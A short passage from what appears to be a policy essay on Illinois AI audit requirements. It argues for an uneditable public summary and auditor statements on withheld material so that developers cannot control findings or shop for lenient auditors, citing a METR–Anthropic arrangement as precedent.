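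But requiring an audit doesn't determine who may read the report. If Illinois let the auditor give the full report only to the developer and a short certificate to everyone else, the developer would control the findings, as the hospital does with its penetration test. If developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies do for their financial accounts, an auditor known for being strict could also lose work to a more lenient one. The state could limit both problems by requiring a public summary that the developer can't edit, with a statement from the auditor on what the developer withheld and whether the conclusions depend on it. METR negotiated roughly those terms with Anthropic, so a large developer can evidently accept them.
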